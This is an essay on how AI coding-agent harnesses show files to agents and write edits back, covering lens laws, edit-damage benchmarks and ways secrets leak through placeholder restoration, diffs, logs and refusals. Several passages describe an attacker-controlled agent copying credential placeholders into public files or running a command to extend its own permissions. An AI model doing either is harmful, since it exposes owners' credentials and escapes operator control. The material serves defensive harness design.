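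Other mistakes happen because the agent hasn't seen the rest of the file. If it adds a Python function called `parse_date` near the top, and line 1,400 already defines a function with that name, the later definition overrides the new one. An instruction to replace every `timeout = 30` also changes lines that the agent has never read. Searching the whole file before the edit would reveal both problems.

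### Why a summary has no general put

Take a small Python module:

```
def price(width, height):
    return width * height * 12

def discount(total):
    return total * 0.9
```

A harness might show it as an outline to save space:

```
def price(width, height): ...
def discount(total): ...
```

If the user asks for a 15% discount instead of 10%, the outline contains nothing for the agent to change. The agent could edit a summary in words, such as "`discount` takes 10% off the total", but changing 10 to 15 doesn't determine the new code. The edited summary would fit `total * 0.85`, a version that also rounds to the nearest cent, or one that reads the rate from a settings file.

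Any large reduction in size has this effect. There are 256^2000 possible files of 2,000 bytes and only 256^200 possible outlines of 200 bytes, so on average 256^1800 files share each outline. Foster's proof that lawful puts exist doesn't help, because in that proof `put` can pick any file with the right view. `put` can handle a few edits to an outline, such as reordering the functions, by moving the old code along with the names. Renaming `discount` is harder, since other functions may call it in code that the outline doesn't show.

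The lens laws don't properly apply when a language model writes the summary. `get` has to return the same view each time for the same source, but a model may word its summary differently on every read. PutGet would then fail even after a perfect edit. A designer could treat summaries with the same meaning as equivalent, as in a quotient lens, but no simple program can reliably check whether two summaries mean the same thing.

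An agent should therefore use a summary to find the passage, then open the exact text before editing it. The outline can help by listing source line numbers, which in the example would place `discount` at lines 4–5. The agent reads those two lines, the harness records their hash, and the agent quotes the real code in its edit.

The same rule matters in long sessions, when a harness condenses the earlier conversation to free up space. The agent may have read the full file earlier but now have only a summary of it. A harness that refuses edits to unread files would still count this one as read. It should clear its record of which files have been read whenever it condenses the conversation, so that the agent has to reread the passage before editing it.

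### When "rest unchanged" replaces the rest

A model can also shorten a file itself. Asked to raise the price per unit from 12 to 15 and return the whole module, it might write:

```
def price(width, height):
    return width * height * 15

# ... rest of file unchanged ...
```

A person would read the comment on the last line as a placeholder for `discount`, but a harness that saves the text as it stands replaces the function with the comment. The file is still valid Python, so the error appears only when something calls the missing function.

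Copying the outline back into the file is worse, because `...` is a legal function body in Python. The module still loads and both functions exist, but `discount(100)` returns `None` instead of 90.

A harness can refuse a write that removes a block of code and adds a stub, such as "rest unchanged", that wasn't in the old file. This is better than rejecting all text with such phrases, because some files legitimately contain them. The error message can include an instruction to send a patch with only the changed lines.

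The harness could instead treat the stub as an instruction to copy the old text. It then has to work out which text to copy, with the same risks as matching any other placeholder. In the example, the agent changed the nearest line of code above the stub. If the harness looks for the last unchanged line, it finds `def price(width, height):` and may copy the old `return` line back under the new one. That would do no harm here, because Python never reaches the second `return`, but in a settings file the old value could override the new one.

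### Damage when the model sees the whole document

Laban and colleagues gave their models complete text files, so none of these explanations covers the losses they measured. They ran each edit and its reversal in separate sessions, then compared the result with the original using a method suited to the type of document. For a recipe, the comparison treats 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg as the same and ignores the order of ingredients, but it counts 800 g as an error. This equivalence is like those in quotient lenses, so harmless differences in layout don't affect the scores.

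The scores of the three best models, out of 100, fell steadily:

| Edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| 20 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 71.5 |

The damage behind these averages was very uneven. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of it to single round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points. Within 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such failure. Many edits did almost no harm, so a user who checks a few and finds them perfect may still miss a serious error later.

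The damage was much worse in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Leaving unrelated documents out of the prompt raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. A shorter view can therefore reduce the damage a model does to a document, even though it hides more, provided that `put` restores what was hidden.

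Weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. A check that counts missing lines would therefore catch more of the weaker models' damage. It would also catch many "rest unchanged" stubs, though the study doesn't count those separately. To catch a strong model's damage, the harness has to check the text that should not have changed against the original.

Microsoft Research's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, calls the benchmark a stress test and says that production systems can reduce these errors with checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the follow-up gives no measurements for such systems.

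When an agent edits an Office file, the program that saves the document may also cause unwanted changes. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave three agent products 170 editing tasks and checked whether anything else in the files had changed. OpenAI's Codex made every requested change correctly on the 50 easiest tasks, but in eight of them a hidden worksheet became visible. In another test, a different product reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current result, so the number was right but would no longer update with the data. Some of the benchmark's checks are too strict (one rejected a figure for being more precise than the reference), but the request in these cases didn't include revealing the worksheet or replacing the formula.

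Two studies of Word documents also checked for unwanted changes, although their tasks differ too much from these for a direct comparison. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to match the formatting of one item in a real Word document to that of similar items. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left everything else intact in 89.6% of its outputs. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set 642 editing tasks in artificial Word documents. Claude Code with Opus 5 completed 87.1% correctly, while three people averaged 82.8%. Another 59 of its documents were valid but contained errors, and in only about five of those was the error an unrequested change or a change to the wrong object. However, the checks for each task covered only selected parts of the surrounding document.

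Some failures in these tests clearly come from saving the file. Ding and colleagues describe agents that unzipped a Word file, edited the XML inside and zipped it again. The edit could be correct, but the XML library sometimes renamed labels that other parts of the file still used. Word then refused to open the document or silently dropped the changes.

It is less clear why the worksheet became visible, since either the agent or its spreadsheet library could have changed the setting. Opening the same workbook with that library and saving it without an edit would show which one did. If the worksheet is visible afterwards, the library changed the setting, and a more careful model wouldn't help. The lost formula needs a different check, because the agent may have seen only the formula's result. Repeating the task with the formula in the view would show whether the model still replaces it with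 a number.

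## How secrets escape when changes are written back

Even a `put` that restores every hidden value correctly can leak one, because the agent decides where the placeholders go. Suppose the harness shows the example file with unique labels:

```
API_KEY=[KEY_1]
DB_PASS=[PASSWORD_1]
PORT=8080
```

The user asks the agent to document the project's settings, and the agent copies these three lines into `README.md` to show the format. When it saves the file, `put` replaces the two labels with the values they stand for. The README now contains `s3cr3t` and `hunter2`. If the project's repository is public, the next upload publishes both.

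Every part worked as designed. The mask hid the credentials, the agent copied the labels accurately, `put` restored the right values, and the model's provider never received them. If the agent rereads the README, the mask hides the values again, so the agent sees the labels it wrote. Git keeps earlier versions of the file, so deleting the lines later doesn't undo the leak, and the owner has to replace both credentials.

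The leak requires only that `put` restore placeholders wherever they occur and that the agent choose where to write them. The agent can then copy any secret it has a placeholder for into any file it can write, without reading the secret. It may do this by accident, as in the README, or on purpose if an attacker controls it.

Limiting where `put` restores placeholders would prevent the accident with the README, but it would not stop a shell command from copying the plaintext `.env`. These limits matter most when the agent can reach the file only through the view, because restoration may then be the only way the secret can leak.

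### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about the same kind of mistake at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* explain what went wrong. The compiler kept a billing file that ordinary users did not have permission to write to. A user could still name that file to receive the output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and it did, so the output overwrote the bills.

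The compiler had its own permissions as well as the user's, and the operating system didn't distinguish between them when checking access. A harness that restores placeholders in every file has the same flaw. The harness is allowed to read the password because it needs it to save `.env`, and the agent is allowed to write to the README. Both permissions are reasonable, but if the agent writes the password's placeholder in the README, the harness replaces it with the real password, which nobody permitted. The harness therefore has to check whether a secret is allowed in a particular file before restoring it there.

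Hardy concluded that computers need capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies something and grants permission to use it. An unrestricted label is rather like a capability that anyone can forge. An agent that has seen `[PASSWORD_1]` can easily guess that `[PASSWORD_2]` exists. If the harness keeps one table for the whole machine, `put` would restore that label too, even though the agent has never opened the file it came from. A separate table for each session, holding only the values the agent has encountered, prevents this.

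### Who controls the release

In security research, declassification means deliberately releasing secret information to people who could not otherwise read it. Restoring the password in a public README is a declassification that the agent chose, whereas restoring it in its old place in `.env` releases nothing, because the same people can read it as before.

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a condition for programs that have to release some secrets. Under this condition, as described in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), attackers may learn some confidential information, but they cannot influence the decision to release it or the choice of what to release. The usual condition, noninterference, is too strict for these programs because it forbids secrets from affecting public output at all.

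One way to define the condition compares four runs of a program, as *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) explains. Two runs use the same attack with different secrets, and the other two repeat this with a different attack. If the public output doesn't reveal the secret under the first attack, it must not do so under the second. Here is the comparison for the README, with two edits by the agent in place of the attacks:

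| The agent's edit | README if the password is `hunter2` | README if it is `swordfish` |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the port in `.env` | No password | No password |
| Copies the password line into the README | Contains `hunter2` | Contains `swordfish` |

The README is the same for any password after the port edit but depends on the password after the copy, so the agent's choice of edit caused the release and the harness fails the test. A developer can run this test without a model by giving the harness two invented passwords and two scripted edits, then comparing the public files.

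The definition also covers a later change that exposes a secret. An agent might leave a password in its proper place in a private file, then make the whole file public by changing the list of files that Git ignores. The second step restores no placeholder, so a harness that checks only placeholders would miss it.

### Restoring a value only where it came from

The obvious remedy is to record the file and field each value came from, and to restore it only there. For `[PASSWORD_1]`, the table would hold `hunter2`, `.env` and `DB_PASS`. When the agent saves the README, `put` doesn't replace the label, because the value came from `.env`.

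The harness could then save the label as ordinary text, which is what a reader of the README needs anyway. *The Duality of Information Flow* describes a programming-language version of this choice, in which untrusted code's attempt to declassify information has no effect.

*The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) uses the example of a password checker that has to resist repeated guessing. But a label left in a settings file such as `.env.test` would make a login fail, so in that case the harness should return an error that shows where the label belongs.

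The rule blocks the README leak, but a secret can also escape while staying in its field. An agent can change which server receives a password, as in the earlier `DB_HOST` example, or change what the surrounding code does with the password. Keeping a secret in the same location protects it only if the readers and uses of that location also stay the same.

A harness can instead tie each secret to its permitted destinations. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes an optional feature of this kind, which is off by default:

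1. The operator saves a secret and lists the exact web hosts that may receive it.
2. When the agent runs a command, the command gets an encrypted stand-in instead of the secret.
3. The command's web requests pass through a proxy, a program on the same machine that forwards them.
4. If a request contains the stand-in, the proxy checks the host against the list. Only if the host is on it does the proxy decrypt the stand-in and insert the real value.

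If a secret has no listed hosts, the proxy never sends it anywhere. The proxy also doesn't follow redirects, so a permitted host can't send a request on to another host without a new check. If the agent copies a secret's encrypted stand-in into a README, readers can't use it. A command that bypasses the proxy also sends only the stand-in.

OpenClaw warns that a permitted host can still send the credential back in its reply, where the agent may read it, and that an agent can misuse a service it is allowed to use. The feature covers only commands that OpenClaw's own server runs for the agent. It suits API keys, which programs send over the web, better than database passwords that another program reads from `.env`.

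### When the agent has a good reason to move a secret

Tying values to their fields also blocks useful work. A user may want to rename `DB_PASS`, split one settings file into two, or give the test database the same password as the main one. If the harness blocks all of these, users may turn the protection off or paste the password into the chat, which would be worse.

References make most of these moves safe. The agent can copy `${PROD_DB_PASS}` into another settings file without moving the password, and a copy in the README reveals only the variable's name. If a program can't expand references, the harness can ask the user to approve the move.

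An approval can itself open a leak, as *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) shows with a small program. The program picks a random bit x and shows it to H, a party who may know secrets. It then reads a bit y from H and publishes x ⊕ y, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The random bit is supposed to conceal y. But H knows x, so to pass on a secret bit z, H can send y = z ⊕ x. The program then publishes:

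```
x ⊕ (z ⊕ x) = z
```

Under robust declassification, the programmer has to endorse y, or vouch for it, before y may influence what the program publishes. This endorsement lets H send out the secret, although it looks harmless because x seems to hide y.

A user who approves file edits can make a similar mistake. If the approval screen shows the agent's view, the user sees `DB_PASS=[PASSWORD_1]` in the README, takes it for sample text and approves it. `put` then writes the real password, `hunter2`. The harness should instead ask about the release, for example "Write the value of DB_PASS into README.md, which is public?" It should determine which secret is being written, to which file, and who can read that file without relying on the agent's explanation, because an attacker may have written it.

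Sometimes the user can supply a separate secret instead of moving an old one. OpenClaw's agent can ask for a new entry in the secret store and give a reason. The user types the value into a masked prompt, and the server saves it without showing it to the model. The test database could get its own password this way.

### How existing tools restore values

KeyClaw replaces placeholders with the real secrets throughout the model's reply, so if the model tells the agent to write a README containing a password placeholder, the agent's editing tool receives the real password. This follows from KeyClaw's documented design and is not a reported incident. KeyClaw still keeps the password from the model provider, which is its main purpose.

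Other tools restore values in fewer places:

| Tool | Where it restores a value | What a copied placeholder becomes in a README |
|---|---|---|
| KeyClaw | Anywhere in the model's reply | The real value |
| SlotGuard | In tool calls, at permitted locations | Depends on which locations are permitted |
| airgap | Under the same name in the same `.env` file | The mask text |
| OpenClaw's settings | In the same field of the settings | The mask text |
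| OpenClaw's proxy | In requests to listed hosts | An encrypted stand-in |

KeyClaw carries this risk, but it also lets the agent rename a setting freely. airgap restores nothing under an unfamiliar name, which is why it lost the password in the rename example and why it wouldn't leak one into a README.

### The OpenClaw fault that saved secrets in plaintext

References protect a file only as long as programs save them as references. In early 2026, OpenClaw could replace them with real secrets when it saved its own settings. In the notes to change number 11560, which fixed issue 11466 on 14 February, OpenClaw (2026) explains the cause. The program replaced each reference with its value when it loaded the settings, then wrote those values back to disk when it saved. A line such as

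```
"apiKey": "${ANTHROPIC_API_KEY}"
```

became one with the actual key. More than 50 places in the code saved settings this way, including the repair program, the setup wizard and the plugins. No agent had to make a mistake, and nobody had to touch the key. Changing any other setting could be enough.

Unlike in the other examples, the source here was safe to read and the working copy held the secrets. The save wrote out the working copy as it was, which broke GetPut. A round-trip test on a file with one reference would have caught the error.

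According to CoClaw's third-party guide, *Config migration writes ${ENV_VAR} secrets into openclaw.json (upgrade security risk)*, users could find a Telegram token in plaintext in `openclaw.json` after an upgrade or the first start of a new version. The guide recommends treating the token as compromised and replacing it, since the file may already be in a backup, a repository or a screenshot. The title of OSV's *GHSA-47q7-97xp-m272* (2026) also names this fault, but its text describes a different one, in which an attacker could infer a token from response times.

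The fix compares values. Before saving, the program reads the current file with its references intact. If a field held a reference, and the value to be saved equals the value of that reference, the program writes the reference back. Otherwise it saves the new value. The tests, which Steinberger co-wrote for *fix: preserve ${VAR} env var references when writing config back to disk*, cover these cases:

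| What happened to the field | What the program saves |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the variable still has the same value | The reference |
| Somebody entered a different key | The new key, in plaintext |
| The variable no longer exists | The loaded value, in plaintext |
| There is no old version of the field to compare | The value, in plaintext |

The last row means that renaming a field could still write its secret to disk, because the new name has no old reference. The airgap tool also looks for a match in the same field, but its working copy holds masks instead of secrets, so the rename there lost the password but revealed nothing.

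The comparison also depends on when the program reads the variable. Suppose the variable changes from an old key to a new one after the settings load. The untouched field still holds the old key, which no longer matches the variable, so the program would save the old key in plaintext. Comparing the field with a snapshot of the variables taken at load time avoids this, and the tests include a case for such a snapshot.

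Comparing values can also make a program restore a reference that the user meant to replace, although this reveals nothing. Suppose a port field refers to a variable that currently holds 8080, and a user enters 8080 to fix the port permanently. Because the values match, the program restores the reference, and the port will still change whenever the variable does.

npm, the JavaScript installer, had fixed a similar problem in its settings in 2023. wraithgar (2023), in *fix: don't overwrite config keys unless they've really changed*, made it save the raw text from the file instead of the expanded values. This is sounder, because the program doesn't have to guess from a value whether somebody changed it. But it has to carry the raw text along with the expanded settings. OpenClaw's comparison worked without changes to any of the 50 or so places that saved settings, which is a good reason to choose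 it for an urgent repair.

The same kind of leak affected a second file, `models.json`, which OpenClaw generates from its settings. The first repair didn't cover this file because it protected one function for saving settings, and other code could still write the loaded values elsewhere. In *fix(models): prevent plaintext apiKey writes to models state*, gambletan made OpenClaw check whether the key equals the value of the provider's standard variable and, if so, write that variable's name instead. The check wouldn't match a key from a variable with another name.

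### Diffs, backups, logs and error messages

A harness can save the right file and still leak through the text it produces along the way. The diff of the port edit, which would show both credentials as unchanged context, is one case. The harness can avoid this by comparing the old and new views instead of the old and new sources:

```
safe diff = difference between get(old source) and get(new source)
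```

If the only change is a new password, this diff is empty, because both views show the same placeholder. The harness should then add a sentence such as "The value of DB_PASS changed", or the agent may think nothing happened.

Masking an ordinary diff is less reliable. When the user replaces `hunter2` with `swordfish`, the diff contains both. A mask built from the current file's secrets will hide `swordfish` and leave `hunter2` readable. The old password may still work, and people often reuse passwords, so the harness has to store former values and mask them too.

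Backups contain the same secrets as the files they copy, but a mask that recognises `.env` by its name may miss `.env.bak`. Correcting a file also doesn't correct its existing backups, so the plaintext key from the OpenClaw settings file stays in yesterday's backup. Masks can damage backups too, so OpenClaw won't make a settings file its "last-known-good" copy if the file contains placeholders such as `***`.

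For each secret KeyClaw hides, its audit log records the time, detection rule, placeholder and destination, but not the secret itself. If the placeholder includes the secret's first five characters, as in the documentation's examples, the log contains them too. KeyClaw also has a debugging option that may log raw parts of requests, and the tool warns users to leave it off in normal use.

Error messages need masking because a program that can't parse a settings file often quotes the line it failed on. If the agent leaves out a quotation mark on a line containing a password, the error may include the password. Error messages can also explain how to lift a restriction. When OpenClaw's proxy refuses a host, its message names the secret and gives the exact command for permitting that host. This is convenient for an operator, but the command must require the operator's authority, or the agent could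 extend its own permissions.

Sometimes the same data appears twice and the mask covers only one copy. OSV's *CVE-2026-43528* (2026) describes such a case in OpenClaw, where duplicate fields in the settings could return secrets unmasked.

### What a refusal can reveal

The decision to accept or refuse an edit is also information. The secure lenses of Foster, Pierce and Zdancewic have two laws about such leaks. For a given reader, write s ≡ t when two texts agree on everything that reader may know. Let `safe(v, s)` be the test that decides whether `put` may write the view v back to the source s. The laws are:

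```
GetNoLeak:    if s ≡ t, then get(s) ≡ get(t)
SafeNoLeak:   if s ≡ t and v ≡ w, then safe(v, s) = safe(w, t)
```

**GetNoLeak** requires sources that differ only in their secrets to look the same to the reader. Two versions of the example file with different passwords both give `DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]`, so the fixed mask satisfies GetNoLeak. A surrogate with the same length as the password violates it, unless the designer lets the reader know the length. KeyClaw's placeholder violates it by showing the first five characters. A line tag computed from the real text also violates it.

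**SafeNoLeak** applies the same idea to refusals. If the agent submits the same edit to two files that differ only in their secrets, the harness must either accept both or refuse both. The comparison of endorsed text satisfies this law as long as it uses only the old and new views.

A rule that seems sensible can leak a secret. Suppose the harness refuses any new password that matches the old one. If the agent submits `DB_PASS=swordfish`, a refusal for that reason reveals that the old password is `swordfish`, and an acceptance rules it out. A harness that searches the source file for the old text quoted in an edit has the same flaw, because a match confirms a guess. Searching only the view avoids this.

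How much a refusal reveals depends on the secret. Testing guesses for equality is almost useless against a random forty-character key, but a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values. A rule that checks whether a number is above or below the secret reveals more per answer. If a harness refuses any number above a hidden limit between 1 and 10,000, each answer can halve the remaining range, so 14 answers are enough to find the limit. Capping attempts slows this down, but the leak is removed if the harness decides whether to refuse an edit without using the hidden value.

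### Databases that accept or lie

Some views hide even the existence of a value. Suppose a mask removes the `DB_PASS` line, and an agent, seeing no such setting, tries to add one. If the harness replies that the name already exists, it reveals that the hidden line exists.

Databases for classified information had this problem decades ago. *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-Free View Updates*, by Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, describes an older solution called polyinstantiation. When a user with low clearance inserts data that already exists at a higher level, refusing the insertion would reveal the secret entry, so the database accepts the new entry and stores the same item at two or more levels.

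The drawback is that the database now has two versions of one fact, and somebody has to decide which is right. A database can at least label each version with its clearance level, but a settings file has no such labels. It would contain `DB_PASS` twice, and the program that reads it might use the wrong password. For most credentials, it is better to show the agent a placeholder so that it knows the setting exists.

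Accepted edits can reveal secrets too. Suppose a rule requires either a public login page or a hidden maintenance login to be on. A user switches on the public page, and the system reports that the page was off before. The user can infer that the maintenance login is on.

In their 2009 paper, Biskup and his co-authors handle both kinds of leak by letting the database lie. The system keeps a log of what the user knows, including general rules and earlier answers. When the user asks to change a value, it goes through these steps:

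1. If the value already holds in the user's view of the database, the system says so and changes nothing.
2. If the user's own knowledge shows that the change would break a rule or reveal a secret, the system refuses.
3. If the change would really break a rule, and saying so reveals no secret, the system refuses.
4. Otherwise the system reports success. If the change would break a rule, it leaves the database as it was, and the report is a lie.

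An example modelled on theirs shows why the last step is necessary. A web service needs a certificate before it can be public, and a service under secret investigation must not be public. The service in the example has no certificate and is under investigation. The user asks to make it public, and the system refuses, which is safe because the missing certificate would explain the refusal. The user then installs a certificate and asks again. Only the investigation could explain a second refusal, so the system reports success and keeps the service private.

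Biskup and colleagues prove that this method keeps the protected facts secret and that users can undo their updates. They avoid the ambiguities of ordinary view updates by allowing only changes to single true-or-false statements. However, the method can give false reports to an agent that edits files. An agent that wrongly believes the service is public may spend an hour looking for a network fault, or tell the user that the work is finished.

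A harness can usually avoid both the leak and the lie by refusing more broadly. If agents may never make any service public, a refusal doesn't reveal whether a service is under investigation. But the agent then can't publish services that nobody is investigating either, so the user has to publish them or approve the change.

When several agents work on the same file, secrets can also leak through the effect of one agent's changes on what the others see. Biskup, Gogolin and colleagues (2011) extended the lying method to refresh other users' views without revealing secrets. A mild form of this problem occurs in a file harness when a colleague replaces a hidden password. If the harness rejects an agent's edit because the source has changed, but the agent's view looks the same, the agent can infer that a hidden value changed. Applying harmless edits through a new span map avoids most of these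 rejections. The harness should still refuse any edit that would delete the new password, even though the refusal can reveal that the password changed, because that information is seldom much use to an attacker.
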